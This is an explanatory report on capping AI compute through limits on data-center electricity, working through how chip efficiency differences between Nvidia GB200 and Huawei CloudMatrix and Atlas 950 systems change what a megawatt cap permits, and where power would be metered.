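# Electric power as a unit for capping AI compute when countries' chips differ in energy efficiency

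## What a power cap on AI compute is

A power cap on AI compute is a treaty limit on the electricity that AI data centers may use. The cap can limit power, in megawatts, or total energy over a month or a year, in megawatt-hours. "Compute" means the calculation that chips perform. Governments might want to limit it because the most capable AI models are produced by enormous calculations on specialized chips, which are mostly housed in large data centers that run day and night. Other things equal, reducing the electricity these data centers use reduces the amount of calculation they can do.

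No country has signed a treaty capping the power used for AI compute. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a new channel for AI safety, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), but that agreement sets no limits. A power cap uses electricity as a proxy for compute. Electricity is easy to measure, but the amount of compute it provides depends on the chip. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a Chinese system of 384 AI chips, delivers well under half the compute per watt of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, so equal power caps would give the side with Nvidia hardware more compute.

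### Power, energy and computing rate

Power is the rate at which energy is used. A site that draws 100 megawatts (MW) for a day uses 2,400 megawatt-hours (MWh) of energy. A cap in megawatts limits how fast a country can compute at any moment, while a budget in megawatt-hours limits the total over a period, so a site can run at full power one week and sit idle the next.

Facility power is everything a site draws, including cooling, power conversion and lighting, while IT load is the part that reaches servers, storage and networking. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility energy divided by IT energy over a period. A site that draws 120 MW to feed 100 MW of IT load has a PUE of 1.2. Operators tend to quote an annual average, but a cap in megawatts is most constraining on the hottest afternoon of the year, when the cooling plant works hardest. The relevant figure for a cap is therefore peak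 PUE, the same ratio calculated for maximum capacity.

Load factor is average power draw divided by maximum capacity. A site built for 100 MW that averages 80 MW has a load factor of 0.8 and uses about 700,000 MWh a year, compared with 876,000 MWh at constant full load. Two observers can therefore report different megawatt figures for the same site if one uses the capacity on its building permit and the other uses metered draw.

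Computing speed is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the number of additions and multiplications a chip performs each second on the kind of numbers AI models use. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at about 990 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers (the BF16 format), or roughly one petaFLOP/s (10^15 FLOP/s). It peaks at about twice that on 8-bit numbers (FP8), so a quoted rate means little without its format. Policy writers use the H100 as a reference unit, so a chip that peaks at 2.5 petaFLOP/s in BF16 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. FLOP without the "/s" is a number of operations, which measures the size of a job rather than the speed of a chip.

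### From watts to operations

Two lines of arithmetic connect the electricity meter to the calculation:

> compute rate = (facility power ÷ PUE) × performance per watt
>
> operations completed = compute rate × time × utilization

Performance per watt is peak computing rate divided by power draw. It has to be measured for whole systems rather than bare chips, because dividing a site's power by PUE gives the IT load, which includes memory, processors and networking. Utilization is the share of the peak rate that the chips achieve. It stays below 1 because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and sometimes have no work. Waiting chips still draw a good deal of power, so a site can have a high load factor and low utilization.

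*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of proposed ways to enforce AI agreements, puts the power draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 MW, or 1 kW per chip. This figure is based on a server data sheet, so it is best read as IT load. It implies a peak rate of about one trillion FLOP/s per watt in BF16. For example, a site that draws 120 MW with a PUE of 1.2 has an IT load of 100 MW and a peak rate of 10^20 FLOP/s, equivalent to 100,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilization, it would perform about 10^26 operations in thirty days.

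The same arithmetic works for an energy budget, because a watt is one joule per second and FLOP/s per watt is therefore the same as operations per joule. A megawatt-hour is 3.6 billion joules, enough for at most 3.6 × 10^21 operations on these H100s, or about 1.4 × 10^21 at 40 percent utilization.

A power cap fixes only the first term of the identity. Under an unchanged cap, a country can still get more compute by cutting its PUE (going from 1.5 to 1.2 yields 25 percent more), writing software that keeps the chips busier, or replacing the chips. The first two methods are limited because PUE cannot fall below 1 and utilization cannot rise above 1. Performance per watt has no limit that close, and it differs more than any other term between the two countries that matter. For example, 100 MW of GB200 NVL72 systems and 100 MW of CloudMatrix 384 systems use the same IT power but compute at very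 different rates.

### Why treaty designers look at power

Nearly all the electricity a chip draws leaves it as heat. A site with 100 MW of IT load must therefore continuously remove about 100 MW of heat, using large equipment that usually stands outdoors or on the roof. For this reason, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, thought infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centers. A site that size also needs a heavy grid connection or its own power plant, and neither is easy to disguise as something small.

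Satellites and signals intelligence are examples of what arms controllers call national technical means, a state's own ways of observing another state without its help. Governments that do not trust each other can start to verify a power cap this way. Verifying a rule about what happens inside a chip generally requires the other side to admit inspectors or accept special hardware.

Utilities also already meter electricity in order to bill for it, so the instruments and much of the record-keeping exist. By contrast, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the technical options, lists on-chip compute metering among the mechanisms that do not yet exist in a form good enough for governance. It describes the international proposals as conceptual or at an early stage of negotiation.

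Larger sites are easier to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten judged that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 MW and may miss smaller ones, though they acknowledged that this figure rests on a single analysis of public data. A 10 MW load stands out in a utility's records, but its size alone doesn't distinguish a data center from a smelter or a paper mill. Deliberate hiding makes detection harder. Wasil and colleagues mentioned putting a data center underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water, or placing it inside a power plant. Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that nobody can rule out sites hidden with that kind of effort that hold 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 10 to 100 MW on their conversion.

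### What the published proposals limit instead

Despite those attractions, draft treaties rarely set limits in megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, and the four that set numerical thresholds all did so in FLOP, FLOP/s or H100s.

The proposal most developed as a legal text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* adds a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the training a model gets after its first and largest run. A coalition led by the United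 States and China would enforce the agreement by locating existing AI chips, tracking new ones from the factory and monitoring what they do. Power monitoring is one of several ways to locate the existing chips, along with mandatory reporting, supply-chain records, challenge inspections and whistleblowers.

The identity helps explain why a drafter with this goal would not start from power. On the H100 figures above, 10^24 operations take about 700 MWh, which a 100 MW site uses in seven hours and a 1 MW site in about a month. A 1 MW site is well below the size at which heat and grid records reveal a facility. A cap in megawatts therefore changes how long a forbidden run takes but does not prevent it. MIRI's rules also cover clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents, which draw about 16 kilowatts.

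The other proposals with thresholds are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. Two of them limit the computing rate as well as the size of a run, and a rate converts directly into power. As an illustration, the fourth column below converts these rates into power for H100s using BF16. The thresholds and the last column come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

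| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Ban on computing rates above | IT load at that rate, on H100s | Power monitoring to find hidden sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | none | n/a | yes |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | n/a | no |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | about 10 MW | yes |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | about 100 MW | no |

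A chip with three times the H100's performance per watt would reach Miotti's limit at a little over 3 MW. In that sense, a limit in FLOP/s is a power cap that adjusts for chip efficiency, but applying it requires knowing which chips a facility contains.

The other four proposals concentrate on verifying that parties comply, and three of them discuss how far a power reading can be trusted. Wasil and colleagues put the most trust in it. They described passive energy monitoring, which uses grid data that a state obtains by espionage, and active monitoring, which uses devices that measure activity on the grid. They argued that a decent estimate of a site's total energy use should make it possible to estimate the FLOP it has completed, and so whether the site is larger than the rules allow. They added that such coarse readings may catch only large violations, and that the conversion from energy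 to FLOP needs more research. As a precedent, they cited economists who compare China's electricity use with its reported growth. The conversion reverses the identity above, so it needs a value for performance per watt. An observer who guesses the wrong chip can be off by more than a factor of two, even without other errors.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) preferred to track chips through their supply chain rather than rely on finding secret data centers. They argued that covert sites may be hard to find, and that advances in distributed training will let many scattered sites work as one, which weakens any rule about the size of a single site. They also considered using power consumption to tell what a chip is doing, such as whether it is training a model or only running one. They rated this "likely difficult" against a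 well-resourced state, though perhaps feasible if inspectors got temporary access to the code.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, one of which relies on analog sensors, such as power meters, inside known data centers. The operator declares what its chips have done, a trusted cluster re-runs samples of the declared work, and the sensors provide an estimate of total compute. If the declared work falls well short of that total, the operator has not explained the rest. The open problems the paper lists for this layer include predicting the best utilization a given job can reach on a given cluster and the power signature that goes with it. The paper treats satellite images only as a less robust supplement. Because its power meters are in known data centers, Koopmanschap and Barten do not count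 it among the five proposals that use power monitoring to look for hidden capacity.

### Proposals stated in watts

The debate of late 2026 has mostly moved to limits that AI companies might adopt among themselves, which use different units again. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a score for how well a model compresses text before its later training. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which presents the company's own loss curve and expresses reservations about basing a limit on loss. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their compute in GPU-hours and shift it away from research that makes models more capable. These logs mix Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, so they too need weights to add up compute from different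 hardware.

As of early December 2026, no treaty proposal seems to state its cap in watts. The closest is a blog post by the investor Albert Wenger, *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, written ahead of Xi Jinping's September 2026 visit to the United States. It calls for a deal with China that limits "how many GW of additional data centers can be built", but gives no figure. Wenger argues that AI systems that improve themselves would need massive additional capacity, so even a coarse agreement would cause a significant delay. Data centers of a gigawatt or more would be declared and open to inspection, on the model of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The proposal also includes an accounting system for processors and memory, so it does not rely on power alone.

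The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a domestic bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders, uses an exact number of megawatts to help define which sites it covers, not to cap their power. A site counts as an AI data center if its operator uses it to develop or run AI models at scale. It also counts if its maximum rated capacity or peak load is "in excess of 20 megawatts" and it can either deliver 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool its hardware with liquid. Under the second test, regulators don't have to prove what a site is for. The bill would halt building or upgrading these sites until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and electricity bills, among other things. It would also require the Secretary of Energy to publish each site's energy use every quarter. Ocasio-Cortez's office announced a companion bill on June 24 in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces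 House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

ControlAI campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, but in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* it opposed a ban of this kind, objecting that developers could still build dangerous systems in other countries or in existing data centers. A treaty would partly address the first objection. The second also applies to Wenger's plan, because a limit on additional gigawatts would not cover existing data centers, and their owners could replace old chips with ones that do more work per watt. Sanders's bill is stricter on this point because it bars upgrades to existing AI data centers and includes the server racks in its definition of a data center.

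## Converting megawatts into compute on Nvidia and Huawei systems

Converting a power cap into compute requires knowing each system's peak rate, the number format of that rate, the power the system draws and the equipment that the power figure includes. Published figures for the leading Nvidia and Huawei systems disagree, mostly about power. To show how much this matters, an illustrative base case compares 100 MW of IT load filled with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 to the same load filled with Huawei's CloudMatrix 384.

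### What the two systems contain

The GB200 NVL72 is a liquid-cooled rack that holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips, 36 general-purpose processors and the switches that link them. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a specification page from a chip research firm, lists 2.5 petaFLOP/s per chip in BF16, so the rack peaks at 180 petaFLOP/s. Nvidia advertises 360 petaFLOP/s for the same rack, but that figure assumes sparsity, in which half the values in a calculation are zeros and the chip skips them. Few training runs work that way, and the published rate for Huawei's CloudMatrix is dense, meaning it assumes no skipping. A fair comparison therefore uses 180 petaFLOP/s, since using 360 would double the apparent efficiency gap.

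*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a 16-rack system, with 384 Ascend chips and 192 general-purpose processors in 12 compute racks and switches in the other 4. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) identified the chip as the Ascend 910C and put the system's peak at 300 petaFLOP/s in BF16. That peak is two thirds higher than the GB200 rack's, but the system uses more than five times as many chips.

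The most widely quoted power figures come from an early version of the SemiAnalysis comparison, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. They are 559 kW for CloudMatrix and 145 kW for the GB200, both "all-in", meaning they include networking as well as chips. Dividing each system's compute rate by its power gives the last row of the table.

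| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 72 | 384 |
| General-purpose processors | 36 | 192 |
| Racks | 1 | 16 |
| Peak rate per chip, BF16 | 2.5 petaFLOP/s | 0.78 petaFLOP/s |
| Peak rate per system, BF16 | 180 petaFLOP/s | 300 petaFLOP/s |
| All-in power | 145 kW | 559 kW |
| Performance per watt, BF16 | 1.24 teraFLOP/s | 0.54 teraFLOP/s |

The Huawei system draws 3.9 times the power and computes 1.7 times as fast, so each operation costs it 2.3 times as much power.

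### Why Huawei's system uses more power per operation

Most of the efficiency gap comes from the chips. An Ascend 910C draws about 1.46 kW and a Blackwell chip about 2 kW, counting each chip's share of the power used by the rest of the system. The Ascend uses 73 percent as much power as the Blackwell but delivers 31 percent as much compute.

One reason is the manufacturing process. Chipmakers label their processes in nanometers, and transistors from a newer process generally need less energy each time they switch. Accounts differ on who makes the 910C. Patel and colleagues wrote that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the vast majority of them on its 7-nanometer process, through an intermediary that got around U.S. sanctions. Lockwood, in *Ascend 910*, a set of technical notes, attributes them to the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Either way, the 910C is made on a 7-nanometer-class process,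 while Nvidia's Blackwell is made on a later, 4-nanometer-class process. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, blamed U.S. export controls for Huawei's lag in chip performance and efficiency. That lag may last. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, describes Huawei as stuck on processes of the 5-to-7-nanometer class. Huawei plans to get around the problem by stacking layers of logic, but Epoch AI does not expect an Ascend chip that does so before 2030.

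Weaker chips also need more equipment around them. CloudMatrix has about three times as many general-purpose processors per petaFLOP/s as the GB200 rack, and these draw power too. Some of the extra power is useful, because CloudMatrix also has 3.6 times the GB200 rack's memory capacity and 2.1 times its memory bandwidth (the speed at which chips can read their memory). In the early SemiAnalysis table, Huawei's system uses 2.3 times as much power as Nvidia's per FLOP/s, but 1.8 times as much per unit of memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a model can produce text, so a ratio based on FLOP/s probably overstates the real gap when a data center is running finished models rather than training them.

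Optical links account for the rest. Nvidia fits 72 chips into one rack, close enough together to connect with copper cable. Huawei links 384 chips across 16 racks, and copper cannot carry signals that far at the speed needed. Huawei therefore uses optical links, which need 6,912 transceivers, small modules that turn electrical signals into light and back. That is 18 for every AI chip, and each one draws power all the time.

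Two rough calculations suggest that optics explain roughly 20 to 30 percent of the gap. ServeTheHome, a site that reviews servers, reported Nvidia's estimate that using copper instead of optics saves about 20 kW per GB200 rack. With optics, the rack would draw about 165 kW and the ratio would fall from 2.3 to 2.0. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that new optical units in Huawei's next large system will replace 40,000 conventional modules and save more than 550 kW, or about 14 watts per module. If each CloudMatrix transceiver draws that much, together they draw about 95 kW, a sixth of the system's power, and removing them would lower the ratio to 1.9. The 95 kW figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the CloudMatrix modules are a simpler type that probably draws less.

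In return, Huawei gets 384 chips that work almost as one machine. The CloudMatrix paper reports that bandwidth between servers is less than 3 percent lower than bandwidth inside a server. This helps keep the chips busy, a benefit that peak performance per watt doesn't measure.

### The base case worked through

A GB200 rack draws 145 kW, so 100 MW of IT load supports about 690 racks, with roughly 50,000 chips and a peak of 124 exaFLOP/s (180 petaFLOP/s per rack). A CloudMatrix system draws 559 kW, so the same 100 MW supports about 179 systems, with roughly 69,000 chips and a peak of 54 exaFLOP/s.

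> GB200: 100,000 kW ÷ 145 kW × 0.18 exaFLOP/s ≈ 124 exaFLOP/s
>
> CloudMatrix: 100,000 kW ÷ 559 kW × 0.30 exaFLOP/s ≈ 54 exaFLOP/s

The Huawei site has 38 percent more chips than the Nvidia site but less than half the compute. It has about 54,000 H100-equivalents, measured in BF16, and the Nvidia site has about 125,000.

A treaty that starts from a compute target needs the same calculation in reverse. Reaching 100 exaFLOP/s takes about 81 MW of IT load with Nvidia systems and about 186 MW with Huawei systems. At 40 percent utilization, a training run of 10^26 operations takes the 100 MW Nvidia site 23 days and about 56,000 MWh, while the Huawei site, with the same power, needs 54 days and about 129,000 MWh. An energy budget of 60,000 MWh would therefore permit the run at the Nvidia site but not at the Huawei site.

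These figures assume that both sites achieve the same utilization, which is unlikely. 李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*, a report from Huawei's annual conference in September, quoted a Huawei executive's claim that the company's newer interconnect raises utilization in clusters of 100,000 chips from 20 to 35 percent. In the base case, the Huawei site would deliver 19 exaFLOP/s of useful compute at 35 percent utilization and 11 at 20 percent, while a GB200 site at 40 percent would deliver 50. The GB200 site would therefore deliver 2.6 times as much compute as the Huawei site at 35 percent and 4.6 times as much at 20 percent, although the chips and metered power are the same in both cases.

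### Disagreements over the power figures

SemiAnalysis now publishes a higher ratio than 2.3. In the current article, Patel and colleagues put CloudMatrix at 4.1 times the power of a GB200 rack and 2.5 times the power per operation, although the subtitle gives 2.6 for power per operation. The computing rates have not changed, so the power figures must have been revised. If CloudMatrix still draws 559 kW, the 4.1 figure implies about 136 kW for the GB200 rack, and the 2.6 figure implies about 129 kW.

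Other sources support a figure below 145 kW. SemiAnalysis now lists 1.87 kW of all-in power per GB200 chip, or about 135 kW for 72 chips. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GB200 NVL72 AI server* reported a design power of 132 kW from analyst Ming-Chi Kuo. Lockwood gives around 120 kW for the rack. The table below shows how each GB200 figure changes the base case, with CloudMatrix held at 559 kW.

| Source of the GB200 figure | Power per rack | Huawei power per operation, relative to GB200 | Compute from 100 MW of GB200 | Huawei power needed to match it |
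|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early SemiAnalysis table | 145 kW | 2.3 | 124 exaFLOP/s | 231 MW |
| Patel and colleagues, current text | 136 kW (implied) | 2.5 | 132 exaFLOP/s | 246 MW |
| SemiAnalysis, per-chip figure | 135 kW | 2.5 | 134 exaFLOP/s | 249 MW |
| TweakTown, citing Kuo | 132 kW | 2.5 | 136 exaFLOP/s | 254 MW |
| Patel and colleagues, subtitle | 129 kW (implied) | 2.6 | 140 exaFLOP/s | 260 MW |
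| Lockwood | 120 kW | 2.8 | 150 exaFLOP/s | 280 MW |

The difference between 2.3 and 2.6, the figures in two versions of the same article, amounts to about 29 MW for every 100 MW of Nvidia hardware. That is nearly three times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites start to find sites reliably, so a country could hide a data center of meaningful size within the difference.

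The last row somewhat overstates the gap because the 120 kW figure covers a rack, while the 559 kW figure covers a whole system, including its outside networking. SemiAnalysis's per-chip figure also includes a share of cooling, which IT load excludes. Comparing figures with different boundaries can cause larger errors than any of the disagreements in the table. A Blackwell chip on its own is rated at 1.2 kW, or 2.1 teraFLOP/s per watt, and comparing that with the system figure for CloudMatrix would make Nvidia look 3.9 times as efficient. Under a cap on facility power, the compute each side could run would also depend on its PUE.

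Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) allows a partial check against a real site, a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI estimates that the site holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power, using Ascend 910C chips and the older 910B. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents at 8 bits, where an H100 peaks at nearly 2 petaFLOP/s. The site's 8-bit peak is therefore about 160 exaFLOP/s. If its chips run half as fast in BF16, it delivers about 47 exaFLOP/s per 100 MW, 12 percent below the base case. The older chips would explain a shortfall of that kind. The agreement is weaker evidence than an independent measurement would be, because Epoch AI uses chip efficiency as an input when it estimates the site's compute.

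### What changes at 8 bits

Developers increasingly train and run models on 8-bit numbers, for which the GB200 rack peaks at 360 petaFLOP/s, twice its BF16 rate. CloudMatrix has no direct equivalent because its Ascend 910C chips support 16-bit numbers and INT8, an 8-bit integer format, but have no hardware for FP8, the 8-bit floating-point format. The CloudMatrix paper argues that INT8 achieves comparable efficiency once developers have converted a model to it.

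The ratio depends heavily on whether negotiators accept that argument. If INT8 counts as equal to FP8 and runs at twice the BF16 rate, as it does on Nvidia's chips, the ratio stays at 2.3. If only floating-point work counts, Huawei's systems must stay in BF16 while Nvidia's move to FP8, and the ratio doubles to 4.6. The INT8 argument is stronger for running finished models, which developers routinely convert to integer formats, than for training, which mostly uses floating-point formats.

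### Huawei's Atlas 950

Huawei has followed CloudMatrix with the Ascend 950 generation, which is now in commercial use. Its main product is the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. Huawei uses "SuperPoD" and "supernode" for many chips linked closely enough to work as one computer. Huawei's datasheet lists a cabinet with 64 Ascend 950DT chips that draws about 100 kW and peaks at 31.1 petaFLOP/s in BF16 and 58.8 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits.

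A 100 MW site would hold 1,000 of these cabinets. The next table compares them with the GB200 at 145 kW per rack.

| Format | 100 MW of GB200 | 100 MW of Atlas 950 cabinets | Ratio | Atlas 950 power for 100 exaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 124 exaFLOP/s | 31 exaFLOP/s | 4.0 | 322 MW |
| 8-bit | 248 exaFLOP/s | 59 exaFLOP/s | 4.2 | 170 MW |

On datasheet figures, Huawei's newer system, the Atlas 950, is about a quarter as efficient as the GB200, and in BF16 it is also well behind its predecessor, the CloudMatrix. Much of this is due to the peak rate per chip, which in BF16 is about 0.49 petaFLOP/s for an Ascend 950DT and 0.78 for a 910C. The new chip adds native FP8 and faster memory (4.0 terabytes per second, up from 3.2). A developer who moved from BF16 on CloudMatrix to FP8 on the Atlas 950 would get about 10 percent more operations per watt, though each operation would be less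 precise. A newer chip generation therefore does not necessarily deliver more FLOP/s per watt in every format.

The 100 kW figure is the least certain number in this calculation. Huawei gives it as "power usage" in one place and as the size of the power supply in another, and equipment may never draw as much power as its supply is rated for. If the cabinet actually drew 75 kW, the BF16 ratio would be 3.0. Its draw would have to be as low as 58 kW to match CloudMatrix's efficiency.

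Another correction, for networking power, works against Huawei. The datasheet covers a compute cabinet, but much of the networking sits in separate cabinets, whereas the GB200's 145 kW already includes its switches. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* describes the full 8,192-chip system as 128 compute cabinets plus 32 communication cabinets. If each communication cabinet drew half as much power as a compute cabinet, the BF16 ratio would rise to 4.5, and if it drew as much, to 5.0. Huawei has not published a measured power draw for a complete Atlas 950 system under load, which would settle the ratio.

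Huawei first advertised a peak rate of 1 exaFLOP/s at 8 bits for the version with 1,024 chips. It later changed this to 0.9 exaFLOP/s, which fits the cabinet figures better, since 16 cabinets at 58.8 petaFLOP/s each make 0.94 exaFLOP/s.

Epoch AI projects that compute at the Inner Mongolia site will also grow more slowly than power, reaching 141,000 H100-equivalents on 351 MW in early 2028. That is about 16 percent less compute per megawatt than today.

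### What Huawei has announced since

Huawei updated its plans at its Shanghai conference on September 17, 2026. TechNode reported that customers have more than 1,000 supernodes built from the 910C. If those are all full CloudMatrix systems, they supply about 300 exaFLOP/s in BF16 and draw 559 MW. GB200 racks could supply the same compute with 242 MW. The count is uncertain because reports differ on which supernodes it covers. 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会*, a report on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, applied the figure to the Ascend 950. 董 and 白 (2026), in *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施*, written for the state news agency Xinhua, applied it to Ascend supernodes of all kinds.

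Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, will come in two versions. Huawei plans to release the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and the 960PR in the third quarter. According to 李, the 960DT will reach 2 petaFLOP/s in FP8, twice the rate of its predecessor. A supernode of 4,096 chips should peak at about 8 exaFLOP/s, with an air-cooled version due in the third quarter of 2027 and a liquid-cooled one in the fourth. Huawei has scheduled the Ascend 970 for 2028 and the 980 for 2029 and promises a further doubling of performance. Peddie (2026) noted in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admits supply cannot keep up with demand, and that some of the company's numbers still need a datasheet.

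Power matters most for a cap, but the published plans give only one power figure, the 550 kW that the new optical units save. Across 4,096 chips, that is about 134 watts each, less than a tenth of the 1.56 kW per chip in an Atlas 950 cabinet, so better optics alone will not close the efficiency gap with Nvidia. The rest depends on how much power the new chip draws. If a 960DT draws no more than a 950DT, it will need about 1.9 times as much power as the GB200 for the same 8-bit compute. If its power doubles along with its speed, the ratio will stay near 3.9. Nvidia has also moved to its Vera Rubin generation, so even the lower ratio may leave Huawei as far behind Nvidia's current hardware as it is now.

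The ratio a negotiator would write into a conversion table therefore depends on the number format, the system boundary and the pair of chip generations. For BF16 and whole systems, 2.3 to 2.6 is a fair range for CloudMatrix against the GB200. Counting only 8-bit floating-point work raises it to 4.6. For the Atlas 950, the plausible range is 3 to 5 until someone measures a complete system. A ratio stated without these details could be wrong by a factor of two, and each side would have a published source for the version it preferred.

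## Choosing where to measure: the whole facility, the computing equipment or the chips

The 2.3-to-1 gap between the GB200 and CloudMatrix is based on their IT load, but a treaty could measure power elsewhere. Electricity enters a data center through a transformer at the grid connection. It then passes through uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), whose batteries bridge outages, and power distribution units (PDUs), which split it among the racks. Cooling and lighting also use some of the electricity. Inside each rack, the AI chips use only part of the power the servers draw.

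Epoch AI estimated that in a site full of GB200 racks at peak operation, servers draw 1.53 times as much power as the chips inside them, all the IT equipment together draws 1.14 times as much as the servers, and the facility draws 1.4 times as much as the IT equipment. The site therefore draws 2.44 times as much power as its chips, which account for about 40 percent of the total. If the ratio of facility power to IT power (PUE) were 1.2 instead of 1.4, the chips' share would be 48 percent.

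These multipliers also explain part of the disagreement over the GB200's power. A rack's 72 chips draw 1.2 kW each, and multiplying their total by 1.53 gives 132 kW, the design power that Kuo reported. Multiplying again by 1.14 gives 151 kW, close to the 145 kW in the early SemiAnalysis table, so the 132 kW figure probably covers only the servers. CloudMatrix's 559 kW includes networking, so 145 kW is the better figure to compare it with.

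The next table shows what a 100 MW cap would permit at each boundary, assuming 145 kW per GB200 rack and a PUE of 1.2.

| Where the 100 MW cap applies | Facility power | IT load | Peak compute, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 100 MW | 83 MW | 103 exaFLOP/s |
| PDU output | 120 MW | 100 MW | 124 exaFLOP/s |
| Chips | 201 MW | 168 MW | 208 exaFLOP/s |

A treaty that said "100 MW" without naming the boundary would leave a factor of two open to argument.

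### Metering at the grid connection

Utilities already meter facility power, and another government can estimate it from outside. China's national efficiency standard for data centers, GB 40879 (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Maximum allowable values of energy efficiency and energy efficiency grades*, 2021), sets a similar boundary. It requires operators to meter total consumption before the power enters the transformer, so transformer losses count. A utility's meter misses power that a site generates itself, so a treaty would have to draw the boundary around the whole site.

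A facility's total power does not show how much reaches the computers, so a cap on it rewards operators for lowering their PUE (total power divided by the power used by computing equipment). Less efficient sites have more to gain. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* gives an average PUE of 1.09 for the company's data centers in 2025, so they could increase their computing power by at most 9 percent under the same cap. A site that went from 1.4 to 1.1 would gain 27 percent.

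Climate also affects how much computing equipment a site can run under a facility cap. Google's campus in Storey County, Nevada, had a PUE of 1.09 in the first quarter of 2025 and 1.22 in the third, while its Omaha campus stayed between 1.04 and 1.06 all year. Under a 100 MW facility cap, the Nevada campus could run 92 MW of IT load in winter but only 82 MW in summer. The cap would therefore give operators a reason to build in cooler places.

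Data centers can also cut cooling power by using water on site, which often lowers PUE, according to *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a comparison of large operators. That could strain water supplies in Horinger, the Inner Mongolian county where Huawei has the data center that Epoch AI studied. Judge (2025), in *China*, an analysis for the Uptime Institute, which certifies and surveys data centers, put Horinger's average temperature at about 6°C. Data centers there mainly use evaporative cooling, although the area has extremely high water stress.

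Some operators release heat directly into the sea or a lake. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* reports that Guangdong province has moved some data centers under the sea to save cooling power, and Li and He (2026), in *Lake water tames data center heat*, describe a lake-cooled site in Chenzhou. A facility cap would therefore encourage a form of cooling that, as Wasil and colleagues note, also makes sites harder to find.

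An operator could also buy chilled water from a separate plant next door, which would take the cooling load off the site's electricity meter. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres — Key performance indicators* (2018), an amendment to the international PUE standard, closes this gap by requiring sites to meter cooling fluids and fuel as well as electricity. It converts purchased cooling into electricity at the supplier's own rate, or at 0.4 kWh of electricity per kWh of heat removed if the supplier has none. If a site bought cooling for 100 MW of heat, the default rate would add 40 MW to its total. Treaty drafters could copy this rule.

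### Metering at the power distribution units

A cap on IT load leaves cooling out, so it gives no advantage to cold places. It does need meters inside the building, and the parties would have to agree on where to put them. The international standard, ISO/IEC 30134-2, offers three options. Its second edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators* (2026), labels them basic, intermediate and advanced. RiT Tech's *ISO/IEC 30134-2:2018*, a vendor's summary of the earlier version, gives the measuring points:

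- Category 1 (basic) measures IT energy at the output of the UPS.
- Category 2 (intermediate) measures it at the output of the PDUs.
- Category 3 (advanced) measures it where power enters the IT equipment.

Power lost between the UPS and the servers counts as IT load in category 1 and as overhead in category 3. Suppose a site draws 125 MW, with 104 MW leaving the UPS, 102 MW leaving the PDUs and 100 MW reaching the equipment. Its PUE is 1.20 in category 1, 1.23 in category 2 and 1.25 in category 3. An operator who wants a low PUE would choose category 1, but under an IT cap the same operator would choose category 3 because it gives the lowest IT load.

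Operators know that such choices affect the PUE they report. In an older page, *Helping businesses save energy in the cloud*, Google wrote that a looser reading of the PUE rules, common in the industry, would let it report less than 1.06 for its best site. It reported a fleet average of 1.10, which included every source of overhead.

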